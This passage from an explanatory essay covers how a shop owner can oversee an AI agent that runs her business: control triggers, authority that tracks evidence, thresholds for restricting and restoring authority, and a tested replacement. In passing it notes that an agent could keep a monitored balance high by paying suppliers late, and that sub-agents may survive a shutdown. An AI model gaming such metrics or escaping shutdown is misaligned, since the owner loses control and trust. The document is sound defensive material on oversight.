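Counting her $30,000, the café is worth $120,000 open and $100,000 closed in good times, so it should stay open. In bad times it is worth $70,000 open and $80,000 closed, so it should close. An investor with full control would always close it, and she couldn't afford to pay him not to. If she had full control, he would have to pay her at least $30,000 to close it in bad times, leaving him at most $50,000. If good and bad times are equally likely, he would expect to receive at most $70,000 and wouldn't invest.

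The solution is to give her control in good times and him control in bad times. He then expects $85,000, so he invests, and the café stays open only when it should. Ordinary loans work similarly, because a lender usually gains power over a business only after the business misses a payment.

An AI manager may not care about staying in charge the way the café's manager does, but a trigger can still save the owner work, since she can leave the agent alone while things go well. For example, her bank could block the agent's card whenever the shop's balance falls below $10,000, so that only she could make payments. The trigger should depend on something the agent doesn't report itself, though the agent could still keep the bank balance high by paying suppliers late. The owner must also be able to run the shop at short notice. A false alarm in December could cost her much of the Christmas trade.

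### Authority that follows the evidence

Other 2026 proposals adjust an agent's authority more gradually. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a system that expands or reduces an agent's authority as evidence changes, up to a ceiling set by the owner. In Shajari's example, an agent has shown it can trade shares in normal markets. If the market becomes chaotic, that evidence no longer applies, even though the agent is the same. The system might then lower the agent's trading limit, require human approval or restrict the agent to making recommendations.

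Shajari also deals with decisions that an agent has made but that haven't yet taken effect. Suppose the teapot shop's agent writes an acceptance at 2 a.m. and schedules it for 6 a.m., and the owner reduces the agent's authority at 3 a.m. An email system that checks permission only when the agent writes the message will still send it. Shajari's design would reject it because it checks permission just before the action takes effect. This worked in his tests on simulated trades, but he doesn't claim to have shown that it prevents harm in other businesses.

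*Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) describes a system that moves an agent between several levels of authority, with different thresholds for restricting and restoring it. For example, an owner might restrict an agent when its error rate rises above 4% and restore its authority only after the rate falls below 2%. At 3%, the agent would keep its current level of authority. The gap between the thresholds prevents constant switching between levels, but an agent that has recovered may have to wait to regain its authority.

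These methods, like Dixon's weighted average of an AI's recommendation and a validated one, work best when there is plenty of relevant evidence. A shop's agent may handle thousands of refunds a year but sign only ten long contracts. Even if all ten turn out well, a true failure rate of 26% is hard to rule out, because an agent that failed that often would still have about a 5% chance of ten successes in a row. A good record with refunds doesn't show that the agent can handle contracts, which require different judgment. The owner should keep approving long contracts well after she has stopped reviewing refunds.

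### A replacement the owner can switch to

Shajari notes that AI agents don't respond to penalties as humans do, so the threat of dismissal doesn't restrain an AI manager as it does a human one. Legal liability may make the owner or the vendor more careful, but the agent has no savings for a court to take.

Even if the prospect of being replaced doesn't deter an AI manager, replacement still lets the owner get rid of a bad one. The fallback model that strengthened her position against her vendor can also serve as the replacement. It should preferably come from a different vendor, since a model from the same one may share the fault that made her switch.

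She also needs to know that the replacement works. She could let it run the shop for one quiet day each month. If it earns $100 less than the usual agent on each of those days, the test costs $1,200 a year. The test would show whether she has the passwords, whether the shop's notes are readable outside the first vendor's system, and whether the freelance developer has to be available for the switch.

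Reid and colleagues warn that switching off an agent may not stop other agents it has started. They recommend shutdown commands that reach all of these agents, and time limits that stop any agents the command misses. The teapot shop's owner should also cancel the old manager's card and logins before the new one starts. Otherwise, both managers could order teapots from the same pottery.
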